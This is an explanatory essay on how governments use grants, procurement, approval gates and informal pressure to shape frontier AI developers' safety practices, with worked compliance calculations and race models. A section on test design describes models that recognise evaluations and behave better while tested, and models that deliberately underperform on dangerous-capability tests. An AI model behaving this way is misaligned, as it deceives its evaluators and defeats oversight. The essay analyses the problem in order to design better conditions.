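# Conditional government incentives and approval gates for steering AI developers' safety practices

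## How governments gain influence over AI developers

Governments can change how companies build and release artificial intelligence without writing a rule for the whole industry. The simplest way is a conditional incentive, which gives a developer a benefit or lifts a burden only if it meets a specified condition. For example, a government might give a developer a grant only if it lets outside experts test its models. An approval gate is stricter because it bars a developer from passing a certain point in development or release without official permission. Officials also have discretion to decide case by case whether to grant benefits or permission and whether to enforce requirements. Governments often have a reserve power as well, meaning direct regulation that they could impose, or could already enforce, but are holding back.

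These tools apply mostly to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. There are few of them, partly because building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Officials can therefore bargain with each company individually, which would be impractical with restaurants or builders.

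### From training to release

A developer first runs a very large amount of data through a network of simple processing units and adjusts the strength of the connections between them to improve the results. Those strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A second stage, post-training, refines what the model can do and how it behaves. Much of the recent gain in capability has come from this stage and from extra computing power when the model is used, so a test at the end of the first stage can miss much of what the model will be able to do. The developer then tests the model again, adds protections and decides who may use it, though its own staff may already have been using it for some time.

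A government might want to change several of an AI developer's safety practices. One is capability testing, which checks whether a model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that test results before release do not reliably predict risk in use, and that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. Another is safeguards against misuse, such as refusing requests and monitoring users, which people can still sometimes get around by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Security of the model's weights matters because a thief could run the model without those safeguards, and no one can recall a copy once it is out. Incident reporting gives other developers and officials evidence they would otherwise lack. Outside audit lets someone other than the developer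 check its claims.

The sixth practice is delaying a model's training or release. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, moved the start of training for its next advanced model from November 2026 to January, at least six weeks later, to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment (how far it behaves as its makers intend). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ruled out a security incident as the cause. A developer can also hold back a finished model, which is usually what officials mean when they ask for time.

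Many AI developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. All twelve frameworks include safeguards at release and eleven cover the security of weights, but only nine contain conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it, so governments can now attach duties to the frameworks. Frameworks can change quickly, though. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and reached version 3.4 within the year, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

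### Why developers do less than the public would want

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives the standard account, which rests partly on ordinary economics. When a car's brakes fail, the accident may injure pedestrians who never bought the car, and the maker has too little reason to consider their injuries unless a court or regulator makes it pay. AI failures can spread much more widely, and some could cause more damage than the developer is able to pay for. The threat of a lawsuit then stops working for the largest failures, where the public needs it most. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, so they cannot reward the safer seller with a higher price. The developer may also misjudge the risk.

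Competition makes this worse. If one company cuts its testing to finish sooner, its rivals can expect to fall behind, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier products. Drug makers also gain from being early, yet they do not race to the bottom in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and the market already make drug makers bear more of the cost of failure.

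Proponents concede that the argument assumes a substantial advantage to being first. In many markets the second company does better, because it can learn from the first one's research and mistakes. If AI turned out to be such a market, developers would lose little from a delay and would need less persuading.

There is some evidence that AI developers underinvest in safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of twelve developers. The median company scored about 18% and could triple its score to 54% by adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers. However, the grades cover only written policies, and a company might test carefully but promise little on paper for fear of being held to it.

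On 30 November 2026, Amodei asked Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. This difference is what one would expect from a company that fears its rivals and would accept a longer wait if they had to do the same, though the 14-day wait is a trial and there may be other reasons for the difference. InfoCom reported that Amodei also argued that tighter export controls on China would protect the American lead and so give companies room to be careful. President Trump, by contrast, has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules.

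Developers spend on safety even without government incentives. Business customers want products that work, public failures hurt a company's reputation, and courts can award damages. Developers also want to avoid burdensome regulation, and many of their staff care about the effects of their work. Government incentives add to these motives, so some of the safety work they appear to produce would have happened anyway.

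### Six levers

The table sets out what a government can offer or withhold. The last column describes the position in the United States in general terms.

| Lever | Who holds it | What the developer loses by refusing | Is a new statute needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The legislature, which votes funds and tax relief; agencies that award grants | The grant or the relief, which may matter little to a company with ample private capital | Yes for tax relief and usually for new funds; agencies can direct some existing grant money |
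| Purchases | Departments that buy AI services, defence above all | The contract, and perhaps sales to other government suppliers | Usually not, since procurement law already lets agencies set terms |
| Computing power | Bodies that run public computing centres; authorities that license chip exports or approve power and sites | Cheaper or earlier access to chips, electricity and sites | Usually for new public centres; export authorities already have powers |
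| Legal protection | The legislature, with courts applying the terms | A shield against certain claims or penalties | Yes, as a rule |
| Permission | An agency or court with power to approve or block | The ability to train, release or keep offering a model | Yes for a general gate; existing powers reach some cases |
| Forbearance | Regulators and prosecutors; legislators with a bill in hand | Freedom from an investigation, a penalty or a new rule | No, if the power already exists; otherwise the threat is only as good as the chance of passing a law |

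Governments can use each of these levers to weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them. The US government used its buying power to seek weaker safeguards in March 2026. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company had refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and the administration set out a six-month phase-out of federal use of its tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Adding safety conditions to government purchasing therefore strengthens a tool that later officials may use to reduce safeguards.

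Legal protection takes the form of a safe harbour, which reduces liability for those who meet a stated standard. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already contains a small one, which may shield companies that share qualifying information about threats. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises companies to check that what they share stays within the statute. Amodei does not want a safe harbour for AI safety in general. Under his proposal, a developer that obeyed every new rule could still face ordinary lawsuits for harm.

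Whether a tool requires a new statute strongly affects whether governments use it. Scaling Laws' *Rapid Response* (2026), a podcast discussion with the former White House adviser Dean Ball, covered the executive branch's lack of clear legal authority to vet models before release. Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, so licensing proposals have not taken effect. The remaining tools are contracts, existing grant funds, agreements and older statutes written for other purposes. An administration can use these quickly, but its successor can drop them just as quickly.

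### Conditions, gates and threats

Calling all of these methods "pressure", as people often do, hides differences that matter to the developer and to a court. It is more useful to compare the developer's position after it refuses with the position it would have been in if the government had never asked.

A developer that declines a true condition only misses out on a grant, so it is no worse off than before. If it refuses to cooperate at an approval gate, its model stays unreleased, and the official who blocks the release can cite the law that authorizes the decision. In jawboning, or informal threats, an official uses persuasion or intimidation in place of formal legal process and has no such law to cite. Refusal can leave the developer worse off, and the developer has to guess what the penalty will be and who will impose it.

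Governments can influence AI companies informally without threatening them. The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* lists the voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies and the British government's agreement to test models before launch. It also warns that governments can coerce companies by threatening regulation or withholding benefits. When a government withholds benefits, it can be hard to distinguish a condition from a threat. Refusing a company a new contract because it will not meet a safety term is a condition, while cancelling its existing contracts because it rejected an unrelated request is closer to punishment, although the government uses its purchasing power in both cases.

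A current American review is hard to classify as either a conditional incentive or an approval gate. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for covered frontier models, which are models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the National Security Agency. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In return, the developer gets promises of confidentiality and a say in choosing those partners. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. On paper, the review is therefore a conditional incentive, and a developer can decline it with no stated penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*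 (2026) accordingly lists refusal by major developers as a possible gap in coverage.

But section 5(a) leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them. Anthropic took its new model Claude Fable 5 offline three days after launch and ten days after the president signed the order. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), it did so because the department had sent it a private is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The letter restricted foreign access to the model, apparently because of worries about a jailbreak, a way of getting past its safeguards. CNA reports that the company's most advanced models were suspended for nearly three weeks.

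The June letter cannot have been a penalty for refusing the review, because the agencies had until August to design the framework and there was nothing yet to refuse. Anthropic was already cooperating. It had renegotiated an agreement to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, see its systems before release, as Tom's Hardware had reported in May. A developer considering refusal should weigh how much refusing would raise the chance of such a letter above the chance it already faces. The June episode shows that the government is willing to use this sanction and can do so quickly. If anything, it also suggests that cooperation may not protect a developer.

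Lawyers nonetheless expected companies to feel bound to participate. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggested that participation might be nearly mandatory in practice because of the risk of national security scrutiny, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) raised the possibility that officials would use the review to extract concessions. These forecasts came before any developer had faced the choice, but they are plausible because the Pentagon had shown in another dispute that spring that refusal could have consequences for a company.

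Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to judge the consequences of refusing a review. The benchmark that determines which models are covered is classified, and as of 10 September the White House had not published the framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Under the order, the review is voluntary, but there is no promise that officials will disregard a refusal when they next decide how to use their other powers.

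## Working out how large an incentive must be

A developer that receives a voluntary offer, such as the review under Executive Order 14409, can decline, comply, or accept and only pretend to comply. It could pretend by handing over a weaker version of its model or by running the agreed tests so lightly that they find nothing. The incentive must be large enough to make real compliance the developer's best option.

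### The basic test

The calculation uses five quantities:

- B is the benefit the government offers, at its value to the developer.
- C is the direct cost of complying.
- D is the cost of delay or lost position in the market.
- q is the chance that officials catch a pretence before the developer has safely kept the benefit.
- L is the penalty for a developer they catch.

A developer that complies ends up with B − C − D. A developer that pretends avoids both C and D. It keeps B with probability 1 − q, and with probability q it loses B and pays L, so on average it ends up with (1 − q)B − qL. Compliance is at least as good as pretence when B − C − D is at least (1 − q)B − qL, which simplifies to:

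**q(B + L) ≥ C + D**

The left side is what a cheat expects to lose and the right side is what it saves by cheating.

The second condition is that B must be at least C + D, because otherwise the developer would do better by declining to join. When there is no penalty, the first condition guarantees the second, since q cannot be more than one. With a large penalty, the first can hold while the second fails, and an honest developer then declines. In a voluntary scheme, a penalty can therefore replace only part of the benefit. A credible threat of a mandate changes this calculation, because declining no longer leaves the developer where it started.

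B, the incentive's value to the developer, can differ a good deal from what the government spends. A rich company values a grant at no more than its face value, but it might pay well above the official price for electricity or chips that it cannot get elsewhere. B also falls if the developer doubts that the benefit will last, so a developer that sees a 50% chance of the next administration cancelling it will count only half its value.

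C covers staff time, computing power for tests, secure access for outsiders and the risk that trade secrets leak. It includes only work beyond what the developer would have done anyway, so C is small for a company that already runs most of the required tests.

The value of q depends on what officials may inspect, how skilled they are and whether the auditor has a reason to please the company. It also depends on when the benefit arrives, because officials have time to stop payments made in stages, while tax relief granted in full at the start may be hard to recover. L can include a fine, repayment or exclusion from later contracts, but it has no effect on a developer that is sure no one will catch it.

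### What a 30-day delay costs

Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, or about $5.4 billion a month, citing one source. As an illustration, suppose a new model would add 5% to revenue. A 30-day delay would then cost about $270 million in sales. If officials have an even chance of catching a pretence, there is no penalty, and C is small enough to ignore, B must be at least about $540 million.

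The table shows how the required benefit changes with detection and penalties. Every figure is at least $270 million, because a developer would decline anything less.

| Chance of catching a pretence | Benefit needed with no penalty | With a $270 million penalty | With a $1 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $270 million | $270 million | $270 million |
| 50% | $540 million | $270 million | $270 million |
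| 25% | $1.08 billion | $810 million | $270 million |
| 10% | $2.7 billion | $2.43 billion | $1.7 billion |

Federal AI contracts are small by comparison. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, though it may spend less. Even the full $200 million would not cover the cost of the delay in this example, let alone the larger sum needed to deter pretence.

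This estimate of the loss could be too high or too low. Revenue overstates the loss because serving customers costs money, and contract revenue overstates B for the same reason. Some customers will also buy a month later, so not all of the delayed revenue is lost. But the 5% is a guess, and if the new model added 20%, the delay would cost over $1 billion.

Officials can reduce D much more cheaply by changing the timetable. On these figures, each day of delay costs about $9 million. Suppose the developer needs 21 days for its own final tests and the government wants 30 for its review. Starting both on the same day delays the release by nine days, instead of the 30 it would slip if the government waited for the developer to finish. D then falls to about $81 million and the required benefit to about $162 million, which is within the ceiling of one Pentagon award. If the developer's tests take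 30 days or longer, a concurrent review that finishes on time adds no delay, and the incentive need only cover C.

One drawback of starting review early is that the model may still change, so reviewers may need to check the final version again. They may also find a problem that delays the release, although the public would want that delay.

### What rivals add to the cost of delay

Lost sales are only part of D. A developer that waits may also permanently lose customers, staff and investors to a rival. The evidence on how much this matters comes from mathematical models and one laboratory experiment, not from observations of how real developers responded to an offer.

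*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three, but they also compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

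On these assumptions, a month's delay costs a company about 2.75% of its expected final payoff. Worse odds of winning account for 2.5 percentage points, and waiting longer for the money accounts for the rest. For a company with an expected final payoff of $100 billion, the loss is about $2.75 billion, ten times the lost sales in the example above. However, this estimate treats a month's delay as a month of slower research, so a company that holds back one finished AI model while its researchers carry on should lose much less.

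The 2.75% is also calculated from assumptions rather than measured. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research and run a 75% risk of catastrophe, then calculates how strong the rivalry must be to make that choice rational. With an assumed risk of 25%, the same method gives a monthly cost of about 0.6%.

If a rule slows every company equally, none falls behind the others, so a month's delay costs each company only the 0.25% from waiting. Each also gains from the lower risk of catastrophe, and in the model that gain is large enough that they would accept the slowdown without payment. If just one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals cut research only from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the industry gets only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

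A government that pays companies one at a time to delay therefore spends the most for the smallest effect. It could instead make an offer that takes effect only when all the main rivals have accepted. That would not protect them against foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

Another difficulty with paying for safety work instead of delay is that companies may use the added safety to go faster. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. In the model, if the audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the risk would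 be about 4%.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. That conclusion depends on each company choosing one research share and keeping to it whatever its rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Risk arises whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research improves. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, profit alone leads them to slow down, because a disaster would end their earnings. In between, either racing or slowing down can last, and to slow down, each company may need little more than assurance that the other will too.

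The real industry is probably closer to this second model in one respect, since companies react to each other's releases, but they see much less of each other's unreleased work. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer gap between building a capability and deploying it makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a bigger secret lead before its rival responds. A condition that opens internal models to inspection could therefore both raise q and reduce what a company gains by cheating.

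### Rewards and punishments in a race

A government also has to choose between rewarding careful developers and punishing careless ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two in a simpler race. Two teams repeatedly choose safe or unsafe development until one of them reaches a large prize. Safe development costs extra money and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development moves at a higher speed, s, but with probability p a disaster takes away everything the team has gained. Over time, teams copy whichever approach has earned more.

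Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast as two safe ones but lose their winnings with probability p. As a group, the teams therefore do better with safety when p is above 1 − 1/s. Deterring individual teams takes a much higher risk, because an unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival, where a safe team would win half, and half the prize against an unsafe rival, where a safe team would win nothing. Teams that copy one another therefore end up developing safely only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

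If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the teams do best by taking the risk, and above 78% they choose safety without incentives. Incentives can help only between the two thresholds, where everyone would be better off if all the teams were careful, but each team gains by cutting corners.

In the model, the incentives come from the other team. A safe team can give up some of its own speed to slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, or to speed up a safe one by sharing staff or knowledge. In the middle range, punishment usually works at least as well as reward, and it can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. Rewards work better only when they are both large and efficient. In one example from Han and colleagues, the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the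 receiver gains 3, where a safe team's normal speed is 1. By their formula, a reward of that size lets rewarding teams displace unsafe ones at risks above about 44%.

Below 33%, the ranking reverses because a cheap and powerful punishment still suppresses unsafe development, even though the teams as a group would gain from the faster pace, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when no one yet knows how risky a technology is, and that strong penalties suit technologies already known to be dangerous.

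This conclusion has a serious weakness as a guide to frontier AI. In the model, a disaster ruins only the team that took the risk, and "better for the group" means better for the developers. If an accident also harmed the public, fast and unsafe development would be worthwhile in a narrower range of conditions, and the case against penalties would be weaker. The model also doesn't cover cash payments. The nearest government equivalents to its rewards are earlier access to computing power or a quicker review, and both speed up the race that they are meant to make safer.

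The size of the incentive needed also depends on the prize for winning. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most models of this kind assume a winner-takes-all contest, although several advanced AI systems might coexist. Gan's figures give an idea of how much depends on this assumption, since the racing companies cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 8% when an early lead matters half as much.

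Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of participants chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants in the 60% and 90% groups chose the unsafe move about equally often, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Participants chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had just done so.

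Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this evidence is weaker. The researchers looked for it only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Companies with lawyers and boards may also calculate more carefully than volunteers in a game. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the inequality alone. Increasing an already severe penalty may change developers' behavior less than showing them that their rivals are being careful.

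### Letting developers choose to be bound

A government that does not know the level of risk could let developers decide whether to accept penalties. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) add this option to the race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before the race starts, two teams can agree to develop safely. Only a team that makes this promise and breaks it is punished, so a team that openly refuses can take risks without penalty.

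At low risk, teams that refuse to promise come to dominate, so the penalty no longer holds back development that benefits them all. In much of the middle range of risk, teams that promise, comply and punish cheats come to dominate instead. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes the cheats.

Refusing to commit gives a team no advantage in the middle range because the committed teams play safe only if their rival has also promised. They develop unsafely against a team that refuses, so it cannot win easily at their expense. In practice, one important refusal could send everyone back to racing. The scheme also needs someone to detect broken promises, and when sanctions are weak, some teams promise and then cheat. The White House Accord sets no penalties, so it lacks what makes these commitments work.

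### When a weak requirement lowers safety

An incentive can also fail because it reaches the wrong company. For many AI products, one company builds a general model and another adapts it for a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that setting a low safety standard for only the second company can make the final product less safe.

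In the economic model, the two companies first agree how to share the revenue. The AI model's maker then invests in safety, and the adapter decides how much to add. Each further improvement costs more than the last. Without a rule, the maker still invests something in safety because it receives part of the extra revenue that a safer product earns. If a rule requires the adapter to reach a minimum level of safety, the maker can invest less and leave the adapter to make up the difference. The adapter will do so as long as it still makes a profit.

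The table applies their formulas to a simple case in which both companies have the same costs and split the revenue equally. The units are arbitrary.

| Rule | Maker's safety work | Safety of the final product | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the adapter only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimums of 0.50 for the maker and 1.00 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

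A minimum just below the existing level of safety leads the maker to stop its safety work altogether. The product becomes slightly less safe, the maker earns more and the adapter loses almost all its profit. Suitable minimums for both companies double the level of safety and leave both better off. The companies could not have achieved this through a promise, because once the maker has done its share, the adapter gains by doing less than it agreed to. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

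A purchasing condition could cause the same problem if a department buys an adapted product and sets a modest safety standard only for the company that sells it. Whether it does depends on how the two companies pay each other. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no backfiring in a model with one provider and several competing business customers. In that model, a standard below what the customers already achieve changes nothing, and a higher one increases safety.

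Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue split before the maker does any safety work, so the maker keeps its share even if it leaves that work to the adapter. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the fee afterwards, so a maker that has skimped on safety has a less valuable product to sell, because its customers must spend more to make it safe. An official who wants to know whether a weak standard might backfire should therefore look at the contracts between model makers and their customers.

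Tsoy also compares audits and fines with subsidies as ways of raising safety. Audits and fines cost the government little, but they reduce profits and, if too strict, may drive a provider out of the market. Subsidies increase both safety and profits at public expense. These results assume perfect enforcement, equivalent to q = 1. They cover everyday failures such as bad advice or toxic output, not catastrophes.

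Within those limits, the best target for a subsidy depends on whether business customers add to the provider's safety work. If they do, a modest subsidy to the provider leads customers to reduce their own work by as much as the provider increases its work. The product ends up no safer, so the subsidy has to go to the customers instead. Subsidizing the provider raises the final level of safety only when customers add nothing of their own.

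## Writing a condition that can be checked

The chance that officials catch a developer pretending to comply, q in the compliance inequality, depends heavily on how they word the condition. If a grant requires "responsible development", no inspector can prove that the developer failed to deliver it. Then q is close to zero, and no affordable payment makes real compliance the developer's better choice.

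### What to require

A condition can require a developer to spend a certain amount, follow a process, reach a test result or achieve an outcome. Spending is the easiest to check because it leaves invoices and payroll records, but the developer decides which work to call safety. For example, training a model to follow instructions more closely may reduce some harms, but it also makes the product easier to sell, so a company could count money it would have spent anyway.

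A process requirement tells the developer to do something specific, such as testing whether each new model can help with cyberattacks or keeping the weights on machines that few people can access. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared American security rules for industries including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and defence contracting. Detailed rules promoted consistency and were easier to enforce, but critics complained that companies treated them as a checklist and assumed they were secure once they had completed it.

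Alternatively, the government can set a security goal and let the company choose how to meet it, as the US rules for high-risk chemical plants did with 18 performance standards. A university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building could then control access to that building instead of fencing an open campus. This flexibility requires skilled people in both the company and the government. Small health-care providers struggled to complete the risk assessments that their rules required, and officials had to judge whether each company's plan was good enough. Both problems should be smaller in frontier AI, because the developers have specialist staff and are few enough that officials can read each plan closely.

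### Paying for what officials can measure

Officials could pay for measured results instead of judging plans. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how this can go wrong, using the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

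In the economic model, a worker divides effort among several tasks to get the most pay for the least effort, and cares only about the total effort, not how it is divided. Higher pay for one task therefore draws effort away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus for the measurable task should be, and sometimes a flat wage is best. A flat wage makes sense only if the worker will do part of the job without a bonus. Frontier developers meet this condition because they already do some safety work for their own reasons.

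Suppose a developer has 50 people running tests that the government can score and 50 looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A grant that rewards a higher score might lead the developer to move 40 people from the second group to the first. Each kind of work is worth more when the other is also done. If the total value is the product of the two group sizes, the move cuts it from 2,500 to 900 even though the score improves.

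Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider remedies other than weaker incentives. An employer can restrict the activities that compete for a worker's time, so a grant might bar the staff it funds from working on products. Or the employer can split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weaker ones. A government could pay a developer by results for closing known security holes and give outside researchers a fixed grant to look for unknown dangers.

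### Safety scores that follow capability

A developer's safety score can also rise without any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. They checked how closely each safety benchmark, or standard test, matched the capability score in how it ranked the models. In the table, 100% means an identical order and −100% the exact reverse. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

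| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

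The average correlation between the capability tests was 67.5%, so the first three safety tests correlated more strongly with general capability than capability tests typically did with one another. A developer could improve its score on those three by training a larger model, which it probably planned to do anyway. More capable models did worse on the last two, so an improvement there would be better evidence of deliberate work. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good.

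Small differences in wording can decide what a government pays for. For example, a condition might reward "better calibration", meaning a closer match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that across chat models, one common calibration measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20%. If the condition didn't name a measure, the developer could choose either one.

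More recent research suggests that the link with capability varies. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited safety tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The strength of the correlation between capability and misalignment fell from 0.45 to 0.16 when the group of models was expanded from 21 to 40, and models of similar capability from different companies had different safety scores. Safety tests can therefore reveal something that capability tests miss, but officials need to check each test on current models before attaching money to it. In the same audit, 11 of 22 models refused every request on one test. If the government paid developers for passing that test, it would be paying for something that half of the models already do.

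A contract has to name the test, its version and the scoring formula, as well as the concept to be measured. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models in similar orders, while safety tests with the same label did not. A safety concept may have several distinct parts, so the paper does not attribute the disagreement to poor test construction. If a contract requires only a pass on "a recognised test of honesty", the developer can pick one on which its model scores well.

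The condition should also specify how many attempts are allowed, because scores vary by chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If the pass mark is 90% on a sample of 200 dangerous requests, a model that refuses 88% of such requests overall would pass about 23% of the time. If the developer could submit the best of five independent samples, the chance of passing would rise to about 72%.

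### When the model recognises the test

Even a well-chosen test shows only how a model behaves while someone is testing it. Models increasingly recognise tests, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned, and a model that recognises a test may behave well during it and worse afterwards.

Suppose a model helps with 2% of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 20% when it does not, and the government pays the developer if the measured rate is below 6%. If the model recognises 80% of the test questions, the measured rate is 5.6% and the developer gets paid, although the model would help with 20% of such requests in real use. If the next version recognises 95% of the questions, the measured rate falls to 2.9% even though the model is no safer.

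These figures are invented. The size of the problem depends on how often a model recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. A developer that earns money from the score has little reason to find out how large the problem is. The government can give it a reason by paying for access and full reporting instead of the score, and by asking it to compare test results with a sample of real use. Tests of dangerous skills can fail in a similar way, because a model that deliberately does badly looks less dangerous than it is.

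### Outcomes too rare to observe

A condition on outcomes themselves would not work for the outcomes governments fear most, because they are too rare. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a target that a model must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A model 1,000 times as dangerous as that limit would still have a 99.99% chance of causing no such event in a year. A year without a disaster is therefore almost no evidence that the developer met the target.

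Buhl and colleagues propose that developers write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In their sketch, the developer argues that its model is not capable enough to cause the harm. The developer supports this with test results, reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and forecasts of how much users could improve the model after release. Among other limits on the argument, the developer must write a new case once further training uses more than about 10% of the computing power used for the original training.

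A reviewer of a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, and most practitioners consider them effective, but little empirical evidence shows that they work. Critics say they can give false assurance because they are hard to write well and hard to review. A grant that merely requires a safety case may therefore yield only a long document. To get more than that, the agency needs a reviewer with the skill to find weaknesses and the authority to withhold payment.

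### When to pay

A government can pay in advance, in stages or after an inspection. Payment in advance helps a developer that cannot finance the work itself, but the government has to recover the money if the developer cheats. For example, suppose a developer is offered a $10 million grant for safety work that costs $3.5 million. Officials have a 50% chance of catching a developer that only pretends to do the work. If they catch it, they recover on average half of what they have already paid and impose no other penalty.

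| Payment schedule | Expected loss from pretending | Cost saved by pretending | Better choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million in advance | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | Pretend |
| $4 million in advance, $6 million after inspection | $4 million | $3.5 million | Comply |
| $10 million after inspection | $5 million | $3.5 million | Comply |

Holding back $6 million makes compliance worthwhile without a larger grant or better inspection. Holding back more would deter cheating more strongly, but the developer would risk losing more if a new administration refused to pay for finished work, and officials might use the unpaid balance to demand something outside the agreement. The agreement can reduce these risks by stating exactly what triggers each payment and letting someone outside the agency's leadership decide whether the trigger has occurred.

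The agreement also has to set out what happens after a breach. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators used penalties sparingly. Companies often had to follow a repair plan with deadlines to remain in good standing under HIPAA (the health-privacy law), the chemical-plant rules and FedRAMP (the federal programme that approves cloud services). FedRAMP can also suspend or withdraw a company's approval, though that threat works only on companies that value government business.

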